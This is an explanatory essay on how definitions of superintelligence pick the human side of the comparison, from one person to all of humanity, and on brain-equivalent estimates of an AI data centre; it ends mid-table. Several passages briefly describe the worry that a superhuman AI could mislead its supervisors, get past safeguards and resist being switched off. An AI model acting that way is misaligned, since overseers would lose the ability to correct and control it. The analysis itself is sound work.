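# One person against a data centre: how a common comparison shapes worry about superintelligent AI, and where it misleads

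## What "smarter than humanity" is measured against

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, such as proving theorems, writing software or persuading people. Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build it. Many researchers and public figures want governments to ban its development until someone can show it would be safe.

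The worry behind their demand is that a machine that planned better than its supervisors could mislead them, get past their safeguards and gather resources for ends that nobody chose. People stay in charge of their machines largely because they can outthink them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, give a stark version of this worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that whoever builds a superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

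People on both sides of this argument often picture one human brain facing a building full of computers. In doing so, they assume a human baseline without discussing it, though the choice matters a good deal. The baseline is the person or group whose performance the AI has to beat, along with the time and tools they may use.

Suppose an AI beats the average person at everything. It would upset the labour market, but the average person cannot design a vaccine or break into a well-guarded bank, and nothing in the comparison implies that the AI could. An AI better than the best expert in every field might find the software flaw that nobody else would have found. Even so, experts work among other experts, and a team of auditors can catch a fraudster who is cleverer than any of them. To get past the team, the AI has to beat the team. If it can outperform a large organisation, it might hold its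 own against a company or an intelligence agency. Only when it outperforms everyone alive, working together, does the definition itself come close to implying that no human coalition could stop it. ("Close", because people would start out holding the power stations and the armies.)

### Which human, and how much machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a person, but authors disagree about which human standard to use. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to 1997, when the standard was the complexity and speed of the human brain. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes the labour market the baseline. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), puts AGI at the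 level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a much higher bar, suggesting that readers imagine AGI by thinking of the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of.

"As good as a human" can also be a stricter standard than it looks. AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about the future of AI, notes that no single brain performs at the level of the best brain on every task. An AI that matched the best surgeon, the best chess player and the best tax lawyer would have a combination of skills that no actual person has. Genewein and colleagues think a system that reached expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence.

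The comparison also needs a defined size for the AI side. Compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and an operator with enough compute can run a great many copies at once. It would be odd to call one person against all those copies a comparison of individuals. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, as today's language models do in a sense. They measure it against large groups of people partly to avoid defining where one AI ends and the next begins.

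### Any human, or all humans together

The oldest definition in common use compares a machine with one person. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could then design still better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

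The choice of baseline matters for his argument. No single engineer, however clever, designs a modern AI system and the chips and factories behind it, because that takes many firms. A machine could therefore surpass every individual engineer and still design worse machines than the industry does. For the explosion to start, either the machine must be far enough above any individual to make up for the industry's numbers, or there must be many such machines. Good's phrase "far surpass" allows for the first possibility, but he doesn't specify in his definition how large the gap must be.

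Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate, was vaguer about who the humans are. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes his tentative definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He doesn't say how many humans he means, and most readers probably imagine one person, or a typical one.

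The word "all" makes the trouble plainer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered public figures behind a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025. The call itself doesn't define superintelligence, but the organisers' preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This could mean that the AI beats each human individually, as a chess champion beats one opponent after another, or that it beats all humans working together, as if the whole world could confer over each move. More than 71,000 people have signed, and there is no way to tell which meaning any of them had in mind.

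The organisers' own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses looser wording, with "most" cognitive tasks instead of "essentially all". It also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on AI that could surpass "most individuals" within a few years, a far lower bar than either reading of "all humans".

MIRI has used both a single person and all humans combined as the baseline. *The Problem*, a statement of its researchers' position, discusses when "AI more capable than any human" might arrive, which is Good's baseline again. MIRI's Malo Bourgon went further on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, describing an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". He said that imagining an Einstein of everything still understates the gap, which he compared to the one between an average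 person and a mouse or an ant.

A review in the magazine *Reason*, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The charge has some force against a definition that compares the machine with all of humanity. If a superintelligence can by definition outthink all of humanity combined, then it is true by definition that humanity could not outthink it. It is still an open question whether anyone can build such a machine, and how much a machine that starts with no factories could achieve by outthinking people. The charge mostly fails against a definition that compares the machine with a single person. Being better than any human does not by definition mean being better than all of them combined, so anyone who moves from one to the other needs an argument, which can be checked.

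### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom also distinguished three ways in which a mind could be superintelligent, and they respond quite differently when more people join the human side.

EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the example of programming an operating system in one minute. No number of people could match that, because just dividing up the work would take them longer than a minute.

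A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far outstrips that of "any current cognitive system", as the EA Forum's version of the definition puts it. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* adds that it is especially good at work that divides into parts, and that it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Corporations are the closest human equivalent. A large company can design every part of a smartphone, which no single engineer could. Bostrom reserved the term for something much stronger than existing groups, so this definition, unlike his general one, clearly includes companies and institutions in the baseline.

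Quality is the hardest of the three to define. According to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term to mean a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein discovered but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have.

That last example is a guess about history that nobody can test, and it depends on the word "average". A group drawn from everyone alive would include any Einsteins there are, so quality gives an AI an edge over humanity only if the AI can beat the best minds in the group plus whatever the others add to them. One reader of the article also saw no reason why a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not reach depth, or even speed. This seems too optimistic about speed, because human reaction time limits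 how fast a group can respond. Whether such an organisation could reach depth is an open question, and much of the disagreement over superintelligence depends on the answer.

### A notation for the baseline

If authors leave the human side of the comparison unstated, one remedy is to specify it each time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to do this in 2023. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a *t*-AGI as a system that does better than most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* per task. He told a commenter that he is comparing what an AI can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited amount.

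A 1-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in images or answering trivia. For a 1-hour AGI, the tasks include taking exams, writing short articles and diagnosing patients. For a 1-month AGI, they include supervising large projects and making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks the list for a 1-year AGI covers basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take longer, but he believes people can almost always break them into pieces that can be done without the whole context.

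He then adds a second number. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. Because the standard is now "any group" rather than "most experts", even with *n* = 1 the AI must beat the best person anyone can find. A (1 hour, 1)-AGI is therefore a stronger system than a 1-hour AGI.

Three points on the scale show how quickly it runs away from anything one could measure.

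A test at (1 hour, 1) takes little human work. The examiners hire leading specialists, give them and the AI the same hundred tasks, and have judges mark the answers blind. The specialists spend a hundred hours in total on the tasks.

At (1 month, 10), each task takes ten person-months, so a hundred tasks take a thousand person-months, or about 83 years of labour. Even then, the examiners could not be sure they had picked the best ten people or organised them well. A rich laboratory could manage a handful of such trials.

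The far end is (1 year, 8 billion), which is roughly how Ngo thinks of superintelligence. A single trial would occupy everyone on Earth for a year. Humanity is the only group of this size, and it has never worked on one task together, so there is no score to compare an AI's with. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree on whether it passes, because one imagines eight billion people who are well coordinated and the other imagines them as they are. A famous unsolved problem can partly stand in for the missing trial, since an AI that solves it has done something humanity had not. But most people never tried to solve it, and one problem doesn't cover most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues list the more general problem of measuring general intelligence above the human level with a finite set of tests as unsolved.

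Ngo's readers found a further problem, which affects short tasks as well. The clock starts when the expert sees the task, but the expert's learning started decades earlier. One commenter observed that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many string theory questions within a second, using intuitions built up over years, so these would count as one-second tasks. The same commenter recalled spending a month or two designing a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), after which he could immediately answer questions that nobody had asked before. Ngo replied that questions taken from an expert's own recent work make an unfair test, and that the months of research should count as a one-month task. That is a reasonable answer for the lidar example, but it works less well for a profession. Another commenter pointed out that learning higher mathematics from scratch,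 or becoming a surgeon, takes longer than a year, and a surgeon's training can't be split into short jobs for strangers.

### Ten years with the technology of 2010

People with textbooks, computers and laboratories can do things that the same people could not do without them, and a count of people and hours leaves this out. Genewein and colleagues account for it in their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), first published in June 2026. Under the November 2026 revision, an ASI must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artefacts (education and textbooks, for example) available in 2010.

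The definition includes a date because people become more capable as their tools improve. An AI that outperformed them last year might not do so next year, even if the AI hasn't changed. Without the date, the definition would defeat itself, because humans could reach ASI level on any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Fixing the tools at 2010 keeps the threshold constant as AI improves, and the authors judge that ten years would not be enough to build an ASI with those tools.

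The authors also define a group's performance as the best result that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This fixes a gap in Ngo's notation, where a bigger group might do worse than a small one because its members get in each other's way.

DeepMind's bar is still well short of all humanity. DeepMind likens the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. With 30,000 experts working for ten years, the effort comes to 300,000 person-years, about 27,000 times less than the eight billion at Ngo's far end. But some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and ten years allow for longer chains of experiments than any number of people could complete in one year. An AI might therefore pass Ngo's test and fail DeepMind's, or the reverse.

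The definition measures an AI against humanity in 2010, but the people who face an actual superintelligence will live later and have AI of their own. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still face a human side stronger than the one it was measured against. This does no harm to the definition, but it would be a mistake to treat the definition as a forecast of who would win a conflict, and it was not offered as one.

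One can also try to do without humans altogether. Genewein and colleagues take their bearings from the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent π by its performance over every task μ that a computer could in principle pose:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *V* is the agent's expected reward on the task, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. AGI and ASI are two regions on this scale. But nobody can compute *K* in general, and the paper states that it does not use the score literally. To define where superintelligence begins, it returns to comparisons with groups of people.

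The table sorts the definitions by who stands on the human side, starting with the smallest.

| Human side | Who uses it, and for what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The median person | Genewein and colleagues, for AGI | Most cognitive tasks; people of today |
| Any one person, however clever | Good (1965), for an ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities, by a wide margin |
| Any one person | MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), for smarter-than-human AI | No time or tools given |
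| "Humans", number not given | Bostrom (2014), for superintelligence, as quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Virtually all domains of interest, by a wide margin |
| Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Genewein and colleagues, for ASI | Ten years on one problem, with the technology of 2010 |
| "All humans", singly or pooled | Future of Life Institute (October 2025), for superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
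| Everyone alive, working together | Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, for superintelligence | One year per task; most cognitive tasks |
| Any collection of humans | *Keep the Future Human*, for superintelligence | Intellectual feats beyond any of them |

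## How one person came to stand for humanity

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts, and Ngo compares it with everyone alive, but the popular picture still has one person on the human side. Nobody can trace this picture's origins with much certainty, but an argument, a family of charts, two famous matches and a phrase about YouTube have all helped to sustain it. They have also led people to infer what such an AI could do to everyone else. The authors drew some of these inferences themselves, and readers added others, occasionally contradicting what the author had written.

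### The lone designer

Good argued that a machine able to surpass "any man however clever" could also design better machines. Gizmodo calls this a proof and remarks that discussions of AI rarely leave it out, but it is closer to a definition combined with the assumption that one man can design a machine.

Against that assumption, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) lists recent advances, from mixture-of-experts models (which send each input through only some of their parts) to systems that look up documents before they answer. Human teams conceived, specified and built all of them. The list stops at 2025, so it doesn't show who will build the next advances, but it does indicate what a machine would have to replace.

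Good knew that people work in groups. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then spending slightly more to reach "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He said such machines should communicate with one another so that they could act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. He thought that if the links were tight enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

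So in 1962 Good had a committee on the human side and a network on the other. In the famous definition of 1965 the committee has gone. Even his estimate of the machine's worth uses one man as the unit. He cited a valuation of the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. (He added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale.)

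Good states only that the machine outperforms each individual man and that better machines follow. Readers who take the passage as a comparison with humanity as a whole have to add that comparison themselves.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) criticises the design step on other grounds. It asks whether the human level that a machine must pass is that of the average human or the smartest ever, and sees no reason why either should be a tipping point. Some believers in an intelligence explosion answer that humans are special because they build tools that amplify their own thinking. According to the paper, this assumes what it sets out to prove, that human intelligence is enough to design an AI that can start the process. Another problem is that a great many people built those tools over many generations, so if there is a tipping point, it may not be at the level of one person's intelligence.

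*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) formalises this doubt. Under its assumptions about idealised machines, a single machine cannot design a more intelligent one, and a chain of machines that each design the next must eventually end. The paper doesn't rule out an explosion if the designers collaborate. The result tells us little about real laboratories. Programmers have long written chess programs that beat them, so the paper's notion of intelligence must differ from the everyday one. Still, the result reverses Good's picture, because the explosion fails when the designer works alone.

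### Brains on a price chart

Good also thought it "fairly probable" that, if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no calculations, but the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later supplied many.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. To compare them with people, he estimated the speed of a brain by multiplying its neurons by the connections per neuron and the calculations per second in each connection:

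$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ calculations per second}$$

Other estimates of the brain's speed differ a great deal, but Kurzweil argued that even a large error would move his dates by only a few years. He multiplied his estimate for one brain by ten billion people to get a figure for the human race, 2 × 10²⁶. On his projections, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023, a "village" of roughly a thousand brains around 2030, and the whole human race around 2049. One cent would buy the computing power of one brain around 2037 and of the human race around 2059.

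Kurzweil therefore included all of humanity on his scale from the start, but the way he plotted it can mislead. On his exponential graphs, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so if each step up the axis means ten times more computing, humanity is only ten steps above one person. His trend covers those ten steps in 26 years, which requires computing power per dollar to double about every nine months. A reader could easily conclude that a machine equal to one person is nearly equal to everyone.

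Kurzweil treats the human race as ten billion brains added together and ignores the communication between them. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he estimates that all the biological brains in human civilisation perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, and he calls the figure basically fixed. But the figure would stay the same if a civilisation gained printing, universities and the internet, so it leaves out most of what people mean by civilisation.

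Kurzweil's own work contains a hint of a better count. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a rule for the value of a network with *n* users. Each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, so the value of the whole network is proportional to *n* log *n*. He applied this rule to the internet and to the growth of knowledge, yet a page or two earlier he had again counted the human race as separate brains. By his own reasoning, people who can talk to one another are worth more than the same people counted one at a time. The natural logarithm of ten billion, for ten billion people, is about 23, but this doesn't mean that humanity is worth 23 times the sum of its members, because the rule leaves the constant open and measures value, not computing speed.

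Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. He wrote that the organisation and content of the computing, which he named the software of intelligence, mattered too. But he was sure that a computer that reached the human level would go past it, because machines are fast, remember perfectly and can copy what they learn to one another. That argument is about many machines sharing knowledge. Someone who sees only the chart gets a simpler argument, that a machine becomes cleverer than its owner once the curve crosses the line marked "brain".

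Many people have seen the chart. The investor's blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) calls it the most important one in the technology business. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* notes that, like Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Bostrom with his colleague Anders Sandberg, estimated the brain's computing performance and used it to work out when AI might arrive. *Singularity missed* (2024) objects that people argue about where to put brains on the curve but seldom ask whether they belong on it.

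Intelligence may not be a single quantity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that Kurzweil and Bostrom both seem to assume that it is, so that all intelligent beings could be ranked in order, though neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly suggests testing this assumption by trying to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale from least to most intelligent. Nobody can do this, though it should be possible if intelligence were one quantity. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which most people could not do.

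Kelly goes too far when he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. An AI that did better than people at each task separately would be smarter in a clear sense that doesn't require a single scale. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* uses this sense in the phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks". Kelly's reply is that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no one machine will do everything better than we do. But that is a prediction about machines, and the parrot and the octopus do little to support it. His objection works better against the charts, which do need a single scale.

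### Beating the champion

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Photographs of the matches illustrated the comparison by showing a man at a board, opposite an operator who made moves for a machine elsewhere.

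In Stanford eCorner's *The End Game of AI* (2017), a recorded talk, the technology ethicist Tristan Harris said that once the machine has beaten Kasparov, it is "now better than all human beings at chess". He also said that AlphaGo "beat all of Go players".

A champion has usually beaten the other leading players, or players who had beaten them, so a program that can reliably beat the champion should beat the rest one at a time. Six games decided by a single point are weak evidence that a program can do this reliably, but later chess programs removed any doubt. The result doesn't show how a team would have done, because the rules of a title match forbid a player to consult anybody. Kasparov's 1999 game against a crowd voting over the internet was a rare attempt to pit a champion against many people at once.

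Board games also suit the inference unusually well. One person can hold a whole position in mind and choose a move within minutes, so a group can add less than it could in aircraft design, where nobody can hold the whole design in mind. Aircraft design has no world champion, and if a machine beat the best individual engineer at it, we would learn little about how the machine compared with Boeing.

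Good had already worried in 1965 that a program might beat a grandmaster through an opening trap that somebody had stored in it, which he wrote would be "a hollow victory". He preferred a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 1,440 starting positions, so that neither side could rely on memorised openings.

I. J. Good thought a chess player could already use a computer as a sort of rough paper, and would do much better if programmers wrote chess programs with such a partnership in mind. The machine would bring speed and accuracy, and the player would bring imagination. Until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together. So although he wrote of a machine that could surpass "any man however clever", he did not expect clever men to work unaided. Kasparov and Lee played without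 a computer's help because the rules of their matches required it, but no such rule applies outside competition.

### A supercomputer pointed at one brain

Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, said in the 2017 talk that companies had taken the kind of AI that plays chess and Go and set it to "play chess against this human being's mind". He meant the systems that choose what people see on YouTube, Facebook and other services.

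He soon used the image regularly. Nusca (2018) reports in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products* that he told a health conference that "a supercomputer is playing chess with your mind". He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people who land on a YouTube video have entered a chess match "with a supercomputer pointed at their brain" (openparliament.ca). In a conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, published by ServiceSpace as *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, he described someone who sits down to watch one video and wakes up "from a trance" three hours later.

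In his account, a company gives its AI the goal of keeping people at their screens. The system predicts which of millions of videos will hold a particular viewer, and shows that one. The company turns the attention from each click into money and more computing power, which help the system predict better next time.

For this purpose, one brain is a sensible choice for the human side, because people usually pick their next video alone, in a second or two. Humanity's collective ability to resist is not relevant to that choice. Whether these systems change people's minds as well as take up their time is a separate question, which only measurements of persuasion can answer.

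If two billion people use a service, each viewer faces only a small fraction of its computers. But the service can use everything it has learned from other people's clicks on each viewer, because using that knowledge on one person doesn't leave less of it for the next. It also has people working on it. Harris told the same health conference that every app has 1,000 engineers behind it trying to keep people using it. His supercomputer is therefore a large company, with its machines and what it has learned from its users. He made the same point in 2017 when he said that "we're playing chess against ourselves".

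The chess comparison also suggests that the viewer is a player. In the version Harris gave the Canadian committee, however, the viewer's brain is the chessboard, so someone else could play against the machine. A parent can take the phone away, a rival company can sell an app that blocks recommendations, and a parliament can change what the companies are allowed to do. The idea that people must face the machine unaided is at most partly Harris's. He described people as unaided when they open the app, and he was asking legislators to change that.

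He did extend the image from one person to everyone. Fulde, in *Digital Frankensteins are threatening our democracy*, quotes a version in which the supercomputer points at "the brains of two billion people". In the 2017 talk he brought up the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal, and said something like it had basically already happened. In a later podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called social media "humanity's first contact" with a misaligned AI, and a moment later he described a supercomputer pointed at "your brainstem".

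Here one person comes to stand for humanity within a few sentences. The step has some basis, since a system that steers two billion people separately may well change an election or a culture. But it also assumes that those people don't compare experiences and resist. A system that can steer each of them separately may not be able to overcome them when they cooperate.

### Is the picture as common as its critics say?

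In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (*The Conversation*, February 2026), Celeste Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, and Jennifer Rodger, a biologist, both at the University of Western Australia, object to measuring AI against individual people. They say people judge AI by whether it can write an essay, pass an exam, diagnose a disease or compose music as well as a person, although human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists rely on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and people made language together over thousands of years. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue that this makes the claim that AI is about to surpass human intelligence far less convincing.

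They are right that the tests they list compare an AI with one person, and that passing such a test doesn't show that the AI could replace a hospital or a university. But their conclusion also requires that AI cannot be part of anything collective. They claim that AI systems "process information in isolation", do not cooperate, and have given no evidence that they can take part in collective thinking. This is the weaker half of the argument. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), from the following month, agrees that intelligence is social and ends with the line "No mind is an island". But it applies the idea to machines, pointing to AI agents that are beginning to copy themselves and collaborate at scale, and to the debate it finds inside a single reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). If intelligence belongs to groups, AIs can form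 groups too, and how well those groups perform has to be tested.

The article says "some commentators" claim that superintelligence is near, but doesn't name them. The people who have written most about superintelligence compare it with a single human less often than the article suggests. By 2001, Kurzweil was using the whole human race as his comparison. Bourgon of MIRI speaks of "every human combined", and the *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to "all humans", although that could mean each human separately. Ngo explicitly names groups, as do Genewein and colleagues. The clearest examples of comparison with a single human come from Good, and from MIRI when it writes of AI "more capable than any human".

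People often talk about superintelligence without saying whose intelligence they are comparing it with. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the warning of extinction to a 1983 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected humans to create "intelligences greater than our own". "Our own" could mean one person's intelligence or everyone's combined. The paper also quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that June that we were already past it. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. It is a vivid image for a runaway process, but it includes no human intelligence to compare with the machine's.

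The critics' complaint therefore holds for exams and for Good's definition, but much less for recent definitions of superintelligence. When a definition doesn't specify how many humans it means, many readers seem likely to picture one person, themselves. A handful of prominent statements can't establish this, and finding out would require asking ordinary people what they picture.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected over 12,000 responses across twelve months from a nationally representative sample in the United States, and found 20 dominant metaphors for AI. It also scored how human-like, warm and competent the responses made AI seem. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. People's metaphors are thus related to their attitudes, though those who already distrust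 AI may simply choose darker metaphors. The scores cover only how AI seemed, so they don't show whether respondents imagined it next to one person or many.

### Experiments on words, and on one AI standing for all

An experiment can separate cause from effect better than a survey can. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers believe about it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans online and gave each person seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described systems that "think" and "make decisions", while the others gave the same content in plainer terms. A further group read a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including whether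 humans might one day be unable to turn off advanced AI systems. After dropping people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses, 97 of them from the Doomsday group.

Human-like wording made no substantial difference to readers' opinions, and the statistical analysis favoured a small effect or none. This counts somewhat against the idea that a turn of phrase can frighten people by itself, at least in one sitting; the researchers leave open what years of exposure might do. The Doomsday packet did shift opinions, but its articles differed from the rest in their claims as well as their wording. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The experiment can't show which part of the packet moved its readers. Comparing a lone person with a supercomputer also involves more than word choice.

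*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two other experiments that come closer to the comparison between a single person and an undivided machine. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI, who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work. Others read about an assistant who followed the normal procedure. In the first study, with 720 participants, the bad behaviour made people think worse of similar assistants, about equally for humans and chatbots. In the second, with 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about humans or AIs in general. The bad behaviour still made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but it no longer made them think worse of humans in general when Ezal was human.

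The researchers think people may see AIs as more alike because AIs are outsiders to them. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. There too, people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more readily than from one person's failure to other people.

Judging other AIs by one AI's mistake is partly sensible. Two copies of the same model share their faults in a way that two office workers don't, so one copy's mistake is good evidence about the other. It is less sensible to condemn AIs in general, because they come from different companies and have different training. The result suggests that people who picture one brain against a data centre readily treat the machine side as a single thing, but not that they reduce the human side to one person. If anything, the participants in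 the second study kept in mind that humans are many and varied. Both studies also concerned blame, and a person might well think all AIs are equally untrustworthy without thinking they are equally clever or act together.

Neither Hou and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues varied the human side of a comparison of abilities. An experiment that did so would have to keep the AI the same, because an AI that outperforms ten thousand experts is more capable than one that outperforms a single expert, and readers ought to worry about it more. Both versions would describe the same AI, with the same test results and number of copies, but one would compare it with a lone engineer and the other with the engineer's whole company. If readers of the first version thought it much harder for humanity to switch the AI off than readers of the second did, the choice of comparison would explain the difference.

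## How many minds a data centre amounts to

Anyone who compares a lone engineer, or the engineer's whole company, with a data centre also has to decide how many minds the data centre counts as. Its owner can state how many chips it holds, how fast they calculate and how much electricity they draw. The usual ways of converting these figures into a number of minds can give results that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

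Colossus, a cluster of AI chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee, is a convenient example because its figures are round. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) ranks it as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. The paper gives its theoretical peak speed as 2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. This is the sum of the maximum speeds that the manufacturer advertises for the chips when they work with 16-bit numbers, and real programs run well below it.

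Colossus no longer holds the record for size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the record for November 2026 would be about eight times the size of Colossus, and readers can multiply the results below by eight to match.

### The speed of a brain

The number of brains a cluster amounts to is its speed divided by the speed of a brain, but nobody has measured a brain's speed. Kurzweil estimated it at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a more thorough attempt, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It compares four methods, and Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for it.

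Carlsmith gives most weight to estimating how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Kurzweil's multiplication of neurons, connections and rates was a simple version of this method. Carlsmith finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. A second method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina. He trusts it less, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. A third derives an upper limit on the brain's computing from its energy use, since erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. The last is based on how much information the brain can move around, but he had not vetted those estimates.

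Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹. These figures are estimates of the computing speed needed to do what the brain does, not counts of the brain's own operations. The brain may do nothing that resembles floating-point arithmetic, and a well-designed program might manage the same tasks with far less computation. Carlsmith says his best guess is not a unique "equivalent" of the brain. When people speak of a brain equivalent, they mean a computing speed that someone has estimated would match a brain.

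Carlsmith readily admits that the science behind these numbers is thin. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

His estimate covers only arithmetic. It assumes the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. It also leaves out training, which can take far more computation than use. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

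### Colossus in brains

Each chip in Colossus has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's central figure one chip counts as one brain:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{20}}{10^{15}} = 200{,}000 \text{ brain equivalents}$$

Colossus has a 200,000-to-one advantage over one person, but the world's population of about 8.2 billion outnumbers it by 41,000 to one. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power.

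| Assumed speed of one brain (FLOP/s) | Brain equivalents in Colossus | People alive for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 20 million | 410 |
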